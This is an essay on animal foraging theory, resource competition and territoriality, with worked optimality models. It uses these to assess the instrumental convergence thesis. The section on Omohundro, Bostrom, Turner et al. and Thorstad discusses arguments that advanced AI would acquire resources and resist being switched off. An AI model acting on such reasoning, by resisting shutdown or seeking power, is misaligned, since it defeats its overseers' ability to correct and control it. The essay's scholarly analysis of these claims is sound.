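# Resource competition, territory and food storage in evolved organisms, and what they show about instrumental convergence

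## Natural selection, resources and the idea of instrumental convergence

Resource competition is the contest between organisms for something scarce that they all need, such as food, light, water or space. Plants shade one another, hummingbirds chase rivals away from flowers, red squirrels pile up conifer cones for the winter, and honeybee workers fill combs with honey although they seldom lay eggs. Biologists have studied such behaviour for decades with field measurements and mathematical models, mostly to find out when acquiring more does an organism more good than harm.

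*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that certain means, such as resources, help achieve a wide range of final goals, so agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue them. Some philosophers and computer scientists developed it to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems. Very different organisms also pursue much the same things, but whether this is evidence for the thesis depends on what counts as an organism's goal. Settling that takes some evolutionary theory.

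### Selection and fitness

Charles Darwin's 1859 argument starts from the fact that every species produces more young than can survive. An individual that differs from others in a way that helps it even slightly has a better chance of surviving and passing the difference on. Later biologists reduced this argument to a short list of conditions. Perhaps the most cited version, as Godfrey-Smith noted in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), is Richard Lewontin's from 1970. Its conditions are that individuals in a population vary, that the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. The process requires no foresight, and organisms don't have to know that it is happening.

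*Fitness* is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or gene copies, to later generations. Biologists consider what an organism of that kind would leave on average, so two identical deer are equally fit even if lightning kills one before it breeds. Definitions differ in detail, but most modern ones refer to an individual's expected genetic representation in some future population, according to *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep.

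Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, divides fitness into viability and fertility. Viability is the probability *p* that an egg becomes an adult, fertility is the number *e* of offspring an adult can expect, and fitness is *p* × *e*. A bird with a one-in-ten chance of reaching adulthood and an expected twenty eggs after that has a fitness of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If a heritable habit of eating more as a chick raised *p* to 0.12, fitness would rise to 2.4 and selection would spread the habit. But if chicks with the habit also matured late and lost a breeding season, so that *e* fell to 16, their fitness would be only 1.92 and the habit would become rarer, even though birds with it survived better.

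### What energy and materials are for

Both terms of that product depend on resources. A chick cannot grow without protein and minerals. A small bird burns fuel all night to stay warm, and a female needs calcium for eggshells as well as energy for the yolk. Plants need nitrogen from the soil to build the proteins that capture light. Energy used for one of these jobs is not available for another, so having more of it often helps.

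*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* recounts that in 1886 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that organisms struggle for low entropy, meaning energy in a form that can still do work, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. He did not think they struggle for raw materials, which he considered abundant, or for energy as such, since every warm body contains plenty. Alfred Lotka later argued that organisms that capture and use available energy faster and more effectively have a selective advantage. The ecologist Charles Hall went further, describing energy as a general resource that an organism can use for any need, and said that maximum accumulation allows maximum reproduction.

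Boltzmann dismissed competition for raw materials too quickly, because nitrogen or phosphorus often limits growth where sunlight is plentiful. Hall's description of energy as a general resource seems right. His inference from this to maximum accumulation is weaker, since an organism also uses time and energy to gather, carry and guard what it accumulates.

### Hunger and what hunger is for

An animal can eat because it is hungry, without any aim to reproduce. Biologists therefore distinguish the evolved function of a behaviour from the drive behind it. The *evolved function* is the effect on fitness for which selection favoured the behaviour, whether or not the organism represents that effect. Selection favoured eating because it supplies the energy and materials for survival and offspring. A *drive* is the internal state or mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual. In mammals,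 hunger depends on signals from the gut and fat tissue that act on the brain and change as reserves run down. A neutered cat still gets hungry and eats, although it cannot reproduce.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) uses the common terms "ultimate" for the evolutionary account and "proximate" for the account of the mechanism, and warns against mixing them. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. In Okasha's view, saying that the bee wants the queen's offspring reared instead is a metaphor for the behaviour's function, because the bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to be literally true.

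An organism can respond to one condition when a different one affects its fitness. For example, some freshwater plankton move up and down through the water each day in response to light. Okasha suggests that the benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for whether an animal represents a goal. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. If it stops, its behaviour depends on how much it currently values the food. Dickinson also required that the animal learn which action causes which reward, a condition Okasha finds too strict. Appearances are a poor guide to whether an animal represents a goal. *Portia* spiders seem to plan routes when they take long detours around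 obstacles to reach their prey, but experiments traced the behaviour to a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view. Plants and yeast have no hunger in the ordinary sense, but their uptake of nutrients still has a function.

Evolutionary biologists sometimes treat a whole organism as an agent with one overall goal, fitness, and count finding food or attracting mates as sub-goals. Okasha defends this practice on the condition that the organism's traits all serve the same goal. They usually do, but an ant infected with a certain liver fluke is an exception. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. This helps the fluke complete its life cycle but does not help the ant reproduce.

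### Two kinds of competition

Organisms can compete without meeting. In *exploitation competition*, an organism takes a resource before its rivals reach it, as when a caterpillar strips a leaf and leaves nothing for the next caterpillar. In *interference competition*, an organism keeps others away from the resource, as when a lion drives hyenas off a carcass.

Exploitation favors fast feeding, sometimes even when it wastes food, because other animals eat whatever a slow feeder leaves behind. Interference takes time and energy and risks injury, so it benefits an animal only where excluding others gains it more than it loses. Many animals do both. In autumn, a squirrel competes by exploitation when it harvests cones early, and afterwards by interference when it chases other squirrels away from the pile.

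### How biologists model the choice

Biologists build *optimality models* to work out how much an animal should benefit from acquiring resources. Such a model has three parts. The *decision* is what can vary, such as how long to feed in one place. The *currency* is the quantity that biologists assume the animal maximises, such as net energy per hour. The *constraints* are the limits on the decision, such as how fast the animal can fly, how much it can carry and what its senses can detect.

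Reto Zach's model of crows on the Pacific coast of Canada is an unusually clear example. The crows eat whelks, a kind of sea snail, and break the shells by dropping them on rocks. The decision is the height of the drop, *h*. The crows mainly spend energy on flying up, so the best height minimizes the total climb per opened whelk. If a whelk dropped from height *h* needs *N*(*h*) drops on average, the total climb is *h* × *N*(*h*). The constraint is the strength of the shell, which determines *N*(*h*). From three metres or less, a whelk needed so many drops that the total climb was large. From fifteen metres, it needed about as many drops as from five, so the total climb would have been roughly three times as large. Zach predicted a height of about five metres, and the crows' average was 5.2 metres.

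The choice of currency can change which foraging option counts as better. For example, one 100-second trip might yield 100 joules and use 10, while another of the same length yields 60 and uses 3. The first has the higher net rate of gain, (energy gained − energy used) / time, at 0.9 joules per second against 0.57. The second has the higher efficiency, energy gained / energy used, at 20 against 10. Researchers have to find out which currency fits a given animal, and much of the work on foraging, including the marginal value theorem's rule for leaving a feeding patch, depends on getting this right.

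Any such currency is a stand-in for fitness, which is much harder to measure over a short period. A good fit is evidence that selection shaped the behaviour under roughly the trade-offs in the model, but it does not mean that a crow multiplies heights by numbers of drops. A poor fit may mean, for example, that the modeller left out a trade-off or that the environment changed faster than the population could adapt.

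### Instrumental convergence

The thesis goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following year, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things. His favourite illustration was a robot that only plays chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. It would also benefit from more space, time, free energy and matter, which Omohundro said in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) help with almost any goal.

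Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A drive in this sense is different from a drive like hunger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would normally speak of a drive to file taxes, even though most people file their tax returns and doing so helps with nearly everything else they want.

The standard formulation of instrumental convergence comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values. Resource acquisition is one of them, along with self-preservation and better technology.

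Bostrom also described when acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile. Agents without an easy way to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better not to invest in more, and the same may hold for agents whose rivals are equally powerful. This describes most animals fairly well. At the other extreme, he imagined an agent that wants only 32 paperclips but could keep acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, provided that doing so had no relevant downside, which has never been true for any animal.

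A small calculation shows why having more options helps with many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied simple decision problems in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. If we don't know what the agent values, we can draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can then expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The paper proves more general results for many environments. It also mentions convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar features such as flight in separate lineages, as a related but distinct idea. Biologists can establish that convergent evolution has occurred without showing anything about goals.

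Bostrom's formulation moves from one claim, that certain means would help with many goals, to another, that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a third, much stronger claim, which he thinks the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs:

- **Goal Realization**: there are several things that would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
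- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives the example that he wants money because it would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may decline a useful means when using it would harm its other goals too much. Thorstad accepts that people sometimes pursue money and power, but argues that the leading arguments do not establish the catastrophic claim.

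For organisms, Goal Realization corresponds to whether extra food or space would raise fitness, and Goal Pursuit to whether the organism tries to get them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has no direct counterpart, since it concerns the fate of humanity. Field studies and experiments can measure how far organisms go in acquiring resources, how this affects their rivals, and what makes them stop.

### Two readings of the biology

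If organisms as different as chimpanzees and yeast do acquire more than they currently need, and many of them exclude others from resources, we can interpret this in two ways.

On the *convergence reading*, organisms have many different goals, such as feeding, provisioning a nest or finding a mate, and these goals vary between species. Energy and space are useful for nearly all of them, so nearly all organisms acquire both. The biology would then be a large natural sample of different goals pursued by the same means.

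The *selection reading* explains resource acquisition by evolutionary history. Every lineage has been selected for reproduction in places where energy and materials limit the number of offspring. Creatures with that history would tend to acquire resources whatever they felt or represented, so the sample would reflect a single criterion applied millions of times. Bostrom similarly says it would be no great surprise if evolution had given an intelligent alien motives related to food, energy expenditure, injury and offspring. He adds that an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake.

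The two readings can both fit every measurement and still differ on whether the goal is the individual's drive or the effect on fitness for which selection favoured that drive. Neither fits the usual picture of an agent with one overriding aim very well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts that picture with evolved organisms, which adapt to very different circumstances and take opportunities as they come. The most informative cases are probably those where the drive is separate from the animal's own reproduction, as in a worker bee that gathers food for a colony in which the queen does the breeding, and those where an animal stops eating while food remains.

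## When to leave a feeding patch: great tits and starlings

A great tit, a small European songbird, searches an oak for caterpillars. It finds the first few quickly and the rest more and more slowly. Eventually it would do better to fly to the next oak, which still has all its caterpillars, even though the flight takes time and some caterpillars remain on the first tree. When the bird should leave is probably the best-tested question in *optimal foraging theory*, which uses optimality models to predict how animals search for food.

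Optimal foraging theory began in 1966 with two papers, one by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and one by John Emlen. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, lists the four decisions that early work covered: what to eat, which patches of food to visit, when to leave a patch, and how to move around. According to Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms*, the reasoning was that natural selection should favour animals that get the food they need quickly, because they then have more time for other things that affect fitness, such as rearing young or watching for predators.

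### The marginal value theorem

Eric Charnov developed the standard model of patch-leaving in 1973 and published it in 1976 as the *marginal value theorem*. Under this theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the habitat. The average includes time spent travelling between patches, when the forager gains nothing.

Suppose that all patches are alike. Let *g*(*t*) be the number of items a forager has found after *t* seconds in a patch, and let *T* be the number of seconds it needs to reach the next one. Each round of travelling and feeding lasts *t* + *T* seconds, so the average rate of gain is

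*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

To find the stay that gives the highest rate, we differentiate *R* and set the result to zero. This gives

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

The left side is the marginal rate, which is how fast the forager is finding food at that moment. The right side is its average rate over the whole round. Staying another second raises the average only if that second brings in more food than the average, so the forager should leave once the marginal rate falls to the average rate.

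The result depends on a gain curve that flattens as the patch empties. The model also assumes that the forager knows how good the habitat is and can't look for other patches while it is feeding in one.

For a worked example, take *g*(*t*) = 30*t* / (*t* + 10). The patch holds 30 items, and the forager finds half of them in the first ten seconds. It finds the rest ever more slowly and never quite reaches the last. The marginal rate is 300 / (*t* + 10)². Setting this equal to *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*) and simplifying gives *t*² = 10*T*, so the best stay is the square root of 10*T*. If the next patch is 40 seconds away, the forager should stay for 20 seconds and take 20 items. Other stays do worse:

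| Stay in the patch | Items found | Items left behind | Items per hour, including travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10 | 20 | 800 |
| 10 s | 15 | 15 | 1,080 |
| 20 s | 20 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 50 s | 25 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 290 s | 29 | 1 | 316 |

After 20 seconds the forager is finding one item every three seconds, which is also its average over the 60-second round. It leaves a third of the food behind, but not because it is full. Getting five more items would take another 30 seconds, and by following the rule it finds an average of ten items in that time.

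If the next patch is 90 seconds away, the best stay rises to 30 seconds and the forager takes 22.5 items on average. Moving on now takes more time, so the forager does better to take more of what is left first. The theorem's best-known prediction is that foragers should stay longer in each patch when the journey between patches is longer.

Patches in nature differ, and Stephens (1990) points out in *Foraging Theory* that the forager should then leave all of them at the same marginal rate. If a forager in the habitat with 40-second journeys comes across a rare patch with only half the usual food, its rate of finding food there drops to one item every three seconds after about 11 seconds. It has found about eight items by then and should leave.

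Richer surroundings should shorten the stay in any given patch, because they raise the average rate of feeding that the patch must exceed to be worth staying in. Pyke concludes more generally that foragers should stay for less time when patches are better overall, but this depends on how they are better. In the worked example, the number 30 cancels out of the answer, so doubling the food in every patch would not change the best stay. But if the food were easier to find, so that the forager found half of it in five seconds rather than ten, the best stay for a 40-second journey would fall from 20 seconds to about 14.

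### Tests on great tits and starlings

R. J. Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 on great tits in an aviary at Oxford. He hid pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees, so that a bird found food more slowly as it emptied a pot. He lengthened the effective travel time by fitting the pots with lids that took longer to remove. The birds stayed longer at each pot when travel took longer, as the theorem predicted.

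The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* explains that the birds stayed longer than Cowie first predicted from energy intake alone, and that a model also counting the energy spent on travelling and searching fitted far better. Counting this energy lengthens the predicted stay if travelling uses more of it than searching. In the worked example, if each second of travel used a tenth of an item's energy more than a second of searching, the best stay for a 40-second journey would rise from 20 seconds to about 23.

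In his 1984 experiment, Alejandro Kacelnik trained wild starlings that were feeding nestlings to collect mealworms from a dispenser. He varied the travel time by changing the dispenser's distance from the nest. The dispenser released each mealworm after a longer wait than the one before, so Kacelnik controlled the gain curve, which in Cowie's aviary had depended partly on how well each bird searched. A parent had to decide how many mealworms to wait for before flying home.

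The starlings carried larger loads when the dispenser was farther away, and load sizes closely matched the theorem's prediction for a bird that maximises its net rate of energy gain. Predictions based on efficiency were less accurate. The match in load sizes is stronger evidence than Cowie's trend alone, because many models predict that loads grow with distance but few predict the same sizes.

Kacelnik kept the travel time constant within each session, so his experiment couldn't show whether starlings averaged their past journeys or responded only to the last one. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, tested this in the laboratory by varying the travel time. Each of six wild-caught starlings lived in a cage with a computer-controlled feeder, which supplied nearly all its food. To "travel", the bird flew back and forth between two perches either 5 or 60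 times, a number the computer picked at random before each journey. It then hopped on another perch to get food. The first portion took one hop, the second took two more, and the next five took 4, 7, 14, 26 and 52.

The starlings consistently took more portions after a long journey than after a short one, though journeys before the last had no effect. A bird that maximised its rate of intake would have ignored the last journey too, because that time was gone and the next journey was equally likely to be long or short either way.

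Cuthill and colleagues used six other starlings to rule out the possibility that, after a short journey, a bird still had food in its crop, the pouch where birds hold food before digesting it, and had no room for more. Every portion took five hops, and the feeder stopped after the fifth portion. The birds took the same number of portions after short and long journeys, which was the best they could do, so a full crop hadn't limited them after short journeys.

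Cuthill and colleagues worked out that responding to the last journey can be the best policy where travel conditions change over time but tend to persist for a while. A long journey now means the next is likely to be long too, and staying in the patch gives conditions time to improve. Starlings may have evolved in places where this was common, though the experiment can't show whether they did.

Stephens also points out that the theorem gives a condition for the best behaviour, which an animal can meet without measuring its rate of gain at any moment. Biologists have proposed several simpler rules. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) mention leaving after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a period without finding anything. Rules like these seem too simple for mice, at least. *Foraging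 animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* reports that models based on the marginal value theorem explained how long mice stayed in experimental patches better than similar rules did.

### Which prey to take

An animal that comes across a small beetle can eat it or keep looking for a bigger one. The *prey-choice model* treats this as another problem of maximising the average rate of energy gain. Each type of prey has an energy value *e* and a handling time *h*, the time needed to catch and eat it. Its *profitability* is *e* / *h*. The forager should always take the most profitable type. It should take a poorer type only if eating it brings in energy faster than finding and eating something better.

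Suppose a large worm gives 20 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to handle, so its profitability is 2 units per second. A small worm gives 6 units in 6 seconds, or 1 unit per second. If the bird needs an average of 5 seconds to find each large worm, it can gain 20 / (5 + 10) = 1.33 units per second from large worms alone. Eating a small worm would lower that rate, so the bird should ignore them all. If each large worm takes 30 seconds to find, eating only large worms gives 20 / (30 + 10) = 0.5 units per second. This is less than the profitability of a small worm, so the bird should eat every small worm it meets. It should start eating small worms when the average search for a large one takes more than 10 seconds.

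This calculation doesn't include the number of small worms, so a bird that should ignore them when they are rare should also ignore them when they are common. The other unusual prediction is that the bird should either always take a given type of prey or never take it.

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested both predictions by sending food past five captive great tits on a conveyor belt, which let them control how often each type came by. Both types were pieces of mealworm, one more profitable than the other. When both types were scarce, the birds took both. When profitable pieces came often, the birds became selective, however many poorer pieces were on the belt. But they did not switch all at once. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds kept trying the poorer type to check what was available.

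In an interview with Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*, Krebs said he had no reason to doubt the results but acknowledged that other researchers had since corrected the theory and failed to reproduce the findings in full. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) made one of the attempts he mentioned, in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*. They put the two types on the belt in random order so that the birds couldn't predict which would come next. The birds took the profitable type in 95% of cases. When it was scarce enough that the theory predicted they would eat everything, their treatment of the poorer type did not differ statistically from always attacking it in 77% of cases. When the profitable type was common, it did differ in 67% of cases, so the birds had become choosier, but none ever gave up the poorer type completely.

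Stephens also found, across the wider literature, that studies consistently rejected the all-or-nothing rule, while most supported the preference for more profitable prey. He doesn't think the failure is very damaging, since the rule disappears once the model allows some variation in the animal's choices. That seems fair, because a bird that misjudges some pieces, or samples now and then, will take a mixture even if it is generally trying to feed as fast as it can.

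### How well the theory has done

In an early review, *Optimal foraging* (1977), Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded that the data supported the simple models reasonably well. They were optimistic about the theory's future but expected the models to need a lot of modification, for example where energy was not the only thing that mattered. Ten years later, two reviewers writing in the same book disagreed about whether work on the theory had been worthwhile. Thomas Schoener wrote that tests had often verified the theory and that work on it should continue, while Russell Gray considered its models a dismal failure.

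Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 clear matches between observed and predicted numbers. About 64% of the studies had not set out to test exact numbers, leaving roughly 45 that had. Even if all 11 matches came from those 45, about three quarters of those studies lacked a clear match. But Stephens knew of only two exceptions to the prediction that animals stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. He thought this might be the most general finding from two decades of modelling in behavioural and evolutionary ecology.

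These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because almost any model in which animals try to get more food in less time predicts longer stays after longer journeys. The prediction can therefore succeed even when the details of a particular model are wrong, so its success is little help in choosing between models. Stephens had once argued firmly for rate maximising, but he retreated to the weaker claim that foragers tend to choose options that give more food in less time.

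Peter Nonacs reviewed tests of the marginal value theorem in 2001 and found that animals typically stayed in patches longer than it predicted. One explanation he considered was that moving between patches may be more dangerous than staying in one, which would make some extra time there worth the lost food.

Laboratory animals also stay too long, and predation doesn't easily explain why. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and on average rats stayed too long in every condition. Their first visits in a session were about the right length or a little short, but later visits grew longer and in some conditions reached nearly twice the optimum. The rats may have had less reason to hurry once they had eaten something, though tiredness would produce a similar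 pattern. Animals may also overstay because they prefer food they can get soon, a preference Stephens reports from other experiments. The next item in the current patch usually comes sooner than anything in another patch.

In their 1987 paper "Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time", Graham Pierce and John Ollason objected to having so many possible explanations. When a prediction fails, the modeller can add a predator or change the currency until the model fits. If researchers can always do this, no observation can count against the idea that animals forage optimally. Pierce and Ollason thought biologists should abandon the approach.

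Pyke replies that revising a model after a failed prediction is normal scientific practice, and that reasonable revisions have generally brought much better agreement with the data. He calls the demand to abandon the theory unscientific. But modellers would also get better agreement if they were free to add whatever made the numbers fit, so agreement alone is a weak defence. A better one is that researchers can test a revision's other consequences. If animals overstay because travelling is dangerous, they should leave earlier when there is safe cover along the way, and researchers can provide cover and see whether they do. Cowie's correction was also reasonable, because biologists can estimate the energy needed for flying and searching without knowing how long the birds stayed.

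Pierce and Ollason were right that a failed test can't show by itself that selection has not optimised foraging, because a poor fit may only mean that the model left something out. This limitation does little harm as long as nobody treats a successful test as proof that animals are optimal.

Successful tests can also turn out to be mistaken. In 1977 John Goss-Custard published observations of wild redshanks, wading birds that pull worms out of estuary mud, that looked like good support for the prey-choice model. On 16 mudflats in England and Wales, the birds took small worms mostly where large ones were scarce. Almost 50 years later, Goss-Custard and colleagues split the same observations into 107 daily averages and allowed for season, tide and temperature, all of which affect whether worms come within reach of a redshank's bill. The relationship reversed, and redshanks that got more food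 from large worms also took more small ones.

The original study had also treated two species of worm as one type of food. The new analysis found that redshanks fed faster where ragworms were common and more slowly where catworms were common. Catworms prey on ragworms, and Goss-Custard and colleagues suggest that ragworms may escape by moving deeper, out of the birds' reach. They now call the 1977 test "spuriously successful". They still think that shorebirds generally feed as fast as they can unless doing so endangers their survival or breeding. Oystercatchers, for example, usually reject the largest cockles, which would give the most energy per second, because breaking into them can damage the bill.

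### Feeding faster and getting more

A bird that follows the marginal value theorem leaves food behind in order to get food faster. The theorem doesn't determine how much the bird gathers in a day. Suppose that an animal in the worked example needs 600 items a day. It finishes in 30 minutes if it leaves each patch after 20 seconds, and in 36 minutes if it stays for 50 seconds. The same rule would help an animal that never stopped eating, so we can't tell from a good fit whether an animal stops when it has enough.

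Other evidence suggests that the value of more food depends on how much an animal already has. Stephens describes experiments from 1980 in which yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds, chose between a steady supply of food and a variable one with the same average. Juncos getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the steady supply, while those getting less preferred the variable one.

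This makes sense if the birds were trying to avoid running short. Suppose a bird can have ten seeds for certain or an even chance of 20 seeds or none. If it needs eight to survive the night, it should take the ten. If it needs 15, it should gamble, because it will die with only ten. A bird that maximised its average intake would have no preference in either case. The juncos' choices therefore suggest that they valued the seeds they needed to survive the night more than extra seeds.

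Rate maximising also leaves out much that affects an animal's fitness. Pyke considers net energy gain a reasonable proxy for fitness when an animal is drinking nectar and no predators are around, but a poor one when its foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. Honeybee workers often return to the hive with their crops only partly full. Predators and digestion can make extra food harmful to a small bird.

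The starlings are useful for studying instrumental convergence because the theorem predicted the average amount of food they took for two different uses. The parents in Kacelnik's field experiment carried most of it to their nestlings, while in earlier laboratory work by Innes Cuthill each bird ate everything itself. The theorem also works for some things that aren't food. A male yellow dung fly fertilises more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds fewer, and finding another female takes time. Geoffrey Parker and R. A. Stuart predicted in 1976 that males should mate for about 40 minutes, and the actual average was 36.

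So the same way of dividing time can serve feeding young, feeding oneself and mating, wherever returns diminish and moving on takes time. This gives some support to the convergence reading, at least if we count these as different goals. But all three contribute to fitness, so the selection reading explains this equally well.

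## When a territory pays: sunbirds and hummingbirds

After a sunbird empties a flower, the flower slowly refills with nectar. The bird can feed there again only if no rival gets there first. The basic version of the marginal value theorem has only one forager, so it leaves out this competition. Many nectar-feeding birds deal with rivals by holding a *territory*, an area from which the owner drives them away. Chasing rivals takes time and a lot of energy, so a territory is worth having only under certain conditions.

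### Economic defendability

Birds differ greatly in what they defend. Some guard only a nest, some a small courtship area, and others several acres in which they feed, mate and raise their young. The ornithologist Jerram Brown, in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), tried to explain this variety with two conditions. Birds must be competing for something they need, and that thing must be economically defendable. A resource is *economically defendable* when the benefits of defending it outweigh the time, energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury, compared with sharing it or searching elsewhere.

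Brandt's cormorants, for example, nest on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast of North America and catch all their food at sea. A cormorant can't keep others away from fish in open water, so it gains nothing by trying, however scarce fish become. It defends only the nest and a few feet around it. A male sage grouse could guard a patch of food for his chicks, but studies suggested that food was not scarce in the breeding season. Guarding it would waste his time and might draw predators to the chicks. Brown described this food as physically but not economically defendable.

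Brown's theory is about what an individual bird gains and loses by defending a territory. The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards had proposed in 1962 that territories evolved to stop populations from growing too large. Brown objected that if limiting the population benefited every bird equally, including those that defended no territory, the genes for defending would not become more common.

Brown also saw that a bird might defend a territory even where food was plentiful. During outbreaks of spruce budworm, a caterpillar that some North American warblers eat, the birds have far more food than they need. But a warbler without a territory can't breed, so an aggressive male that keeps others out may leave more offspring than they do even if he gets no extra food. This complication is mostly absent for birds that defend flowers outside the breeding season, so biologists can compare the energy a bird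 uses to defend its territory with the energy it gains from it.

### A sunbird's energy budget

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf made the best-known comparison of this kind in 1975. They studied golden-winged sunbirds, which weigh about 15 grams, in fields of a flowering mint near Lake Naivasha in Kenya. In *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, an interview with Sridhar (2020), Gill said their grant proposal was a general one about measuring costs and benefits, and they had not set out to study territories. He said Brown's papers had been an important influence.

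Sunbirds store little energy and can starve if they go a day without food, so their daily energy budget is a more reasonable stand-in for fitness than that of a large animal with plenty of fat.

*The Cheapest Way To Go* (Birds Outside My Window, 2013) gives a simple version of the budget, based on Gill's textbook *Ornithology*. Defended flowers hold twice as much nectar as undefended ones because fewer birds drink from them, so the territory's owner can get its day's food in four hours instead of eight.

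| Activity | Energy used per hour | Without a territory | With a territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 4 kJ | 8 h, 32 kJ | 4 h, 16 kJ |
| Chasing rivals | 12.5 kJ | none | 20 min, 4 kJ |
| Sitting | 1.7 kJ | none | 3 h 40 min, 6 kJ |
| Total | | 8 h, 32 kJ | 8 h, about 26 kJ |

Chasing uses about three times as much energy per hour as feeding, but the owner still saves 6 kJ over the eight hours. It gets the same amount of food as a bird without a territory in less time, and it spends nearly all of the spare time perched.

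How much chasing would cancel the saving? If the owner chases for *d* hours and sits for the remaining 4 − *d*, the two budgets are equal when

16 + 12.5*d* + 1.7(4 − *d*) = 32

This gives *d* = 0.85 hours, or about 51 minutes. An owner that had to chase for longer would do better to feed at undefended flowers.

The energy rates are close to those Gill and Wolf used. According to Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of university teaching notes, Gill and Wolf's estimates for sitting, feeding and chasing were equivalent to 1.7, 4.3 and 12.6 kJ per hour. They took the resting rate from a related species and calculated the energy needed for flight from an equation for other birds, rather than measuring the rates on sunbirds. Their slightly higher figure for feeding moves the break-even point from 51 to 57 minutes, so it is only approximate. But the real birds spent far less time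 chasing than that. The energy that Gill and Wolf attributed to chasing on three occasions in March and April is equivalent to 14 to 18 minutes of chasing a day.

### Too little nectar and too much

The saving depends on how much nectar the flowers hold. A sunbird needs a roughly fixed amount of energy each day and spends about the same time at each flower. If flowers hold twice as much nectar, it needs to visit only half as many. Gill and Wolf's figures give a feeding time of 7.74 / *V* hours a day, where *V* is the average number of microlitres of nectar per flower.

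Replacing an hour of feeding with an hour of sitting saves 2.3 kJ, and replacing an hour of sitting with an hour of chasing uses an extra 10.8 kJ. Each hour of feeding saved therefore pays for about 13 minutes of chasing. If defence always doubles the nectar in each flower, the results are as follows:

| Nectar per flower, undefended and defended | Daily feeding time, undefended and defended | Chasing the saving would pay for |
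|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 µl | 25.8 h and 12.9 h | None, since the bird starves either way |
| 1 and 2 µl | 7.7 h and 3.9 h | 49 min |
| 2 and 4 µl | 3.9 h and 1.9 h | 25 min |
| 4 and 8 µl | 1.9 h and 1.0 h | 12 min |

The top row shows why defence should stop when food is too poor. A sunbird is active for about ten hours a day, so a territory that requires 12.9 hours of feeding can't keep it alive, however well it guards the flowers. A bird that can already feed itself in two hours has little to gain from richer flowers. Rich flowers may also attract more rivals, so the owner has to do more chasing for less benefit. Defence should therefore be worthwhile only when the food supply is between a lower and an upper threshold. F. Lynn Carpenter and Richard MacMillen developed this idea into a general model in 1976 and tested it on a Hawaiian honeycreeper, another nectar-feeding bird.

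The lower threshold in the field may be well above the level at which the birds would starve. In Gill and Wolf's *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), territorial males got less than 2 microlitres per flower just before they abandoned their territories. By the formula above, a male getting a little under 2 microlitres per flower could still have fed himself in four or five hours. The males may have left because they could do better elsewhere, which is also part of Brown's comparison.

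### How much nectar the owners kept

The simple budget assumes that defended flowers hold more nectar because the owner keeps rivals away. But Gill and Wolf noted that sunbirds might choose to defend flowers that are already better. In their 1979 paper, they dealt with this by estimating how much nectar each bird lost to others.

The researchers marked up to 100 flower heads in each plot and recorded every visitor for four hours in the morning. They knew roughly how fast the flowers produced nectar and what fraction of it each species removed at a visit (about 90% for a golden-winged sunbird). From this they could work out how much nectar a bird got from a flower and how much it would have got if no rival had been there earlier.

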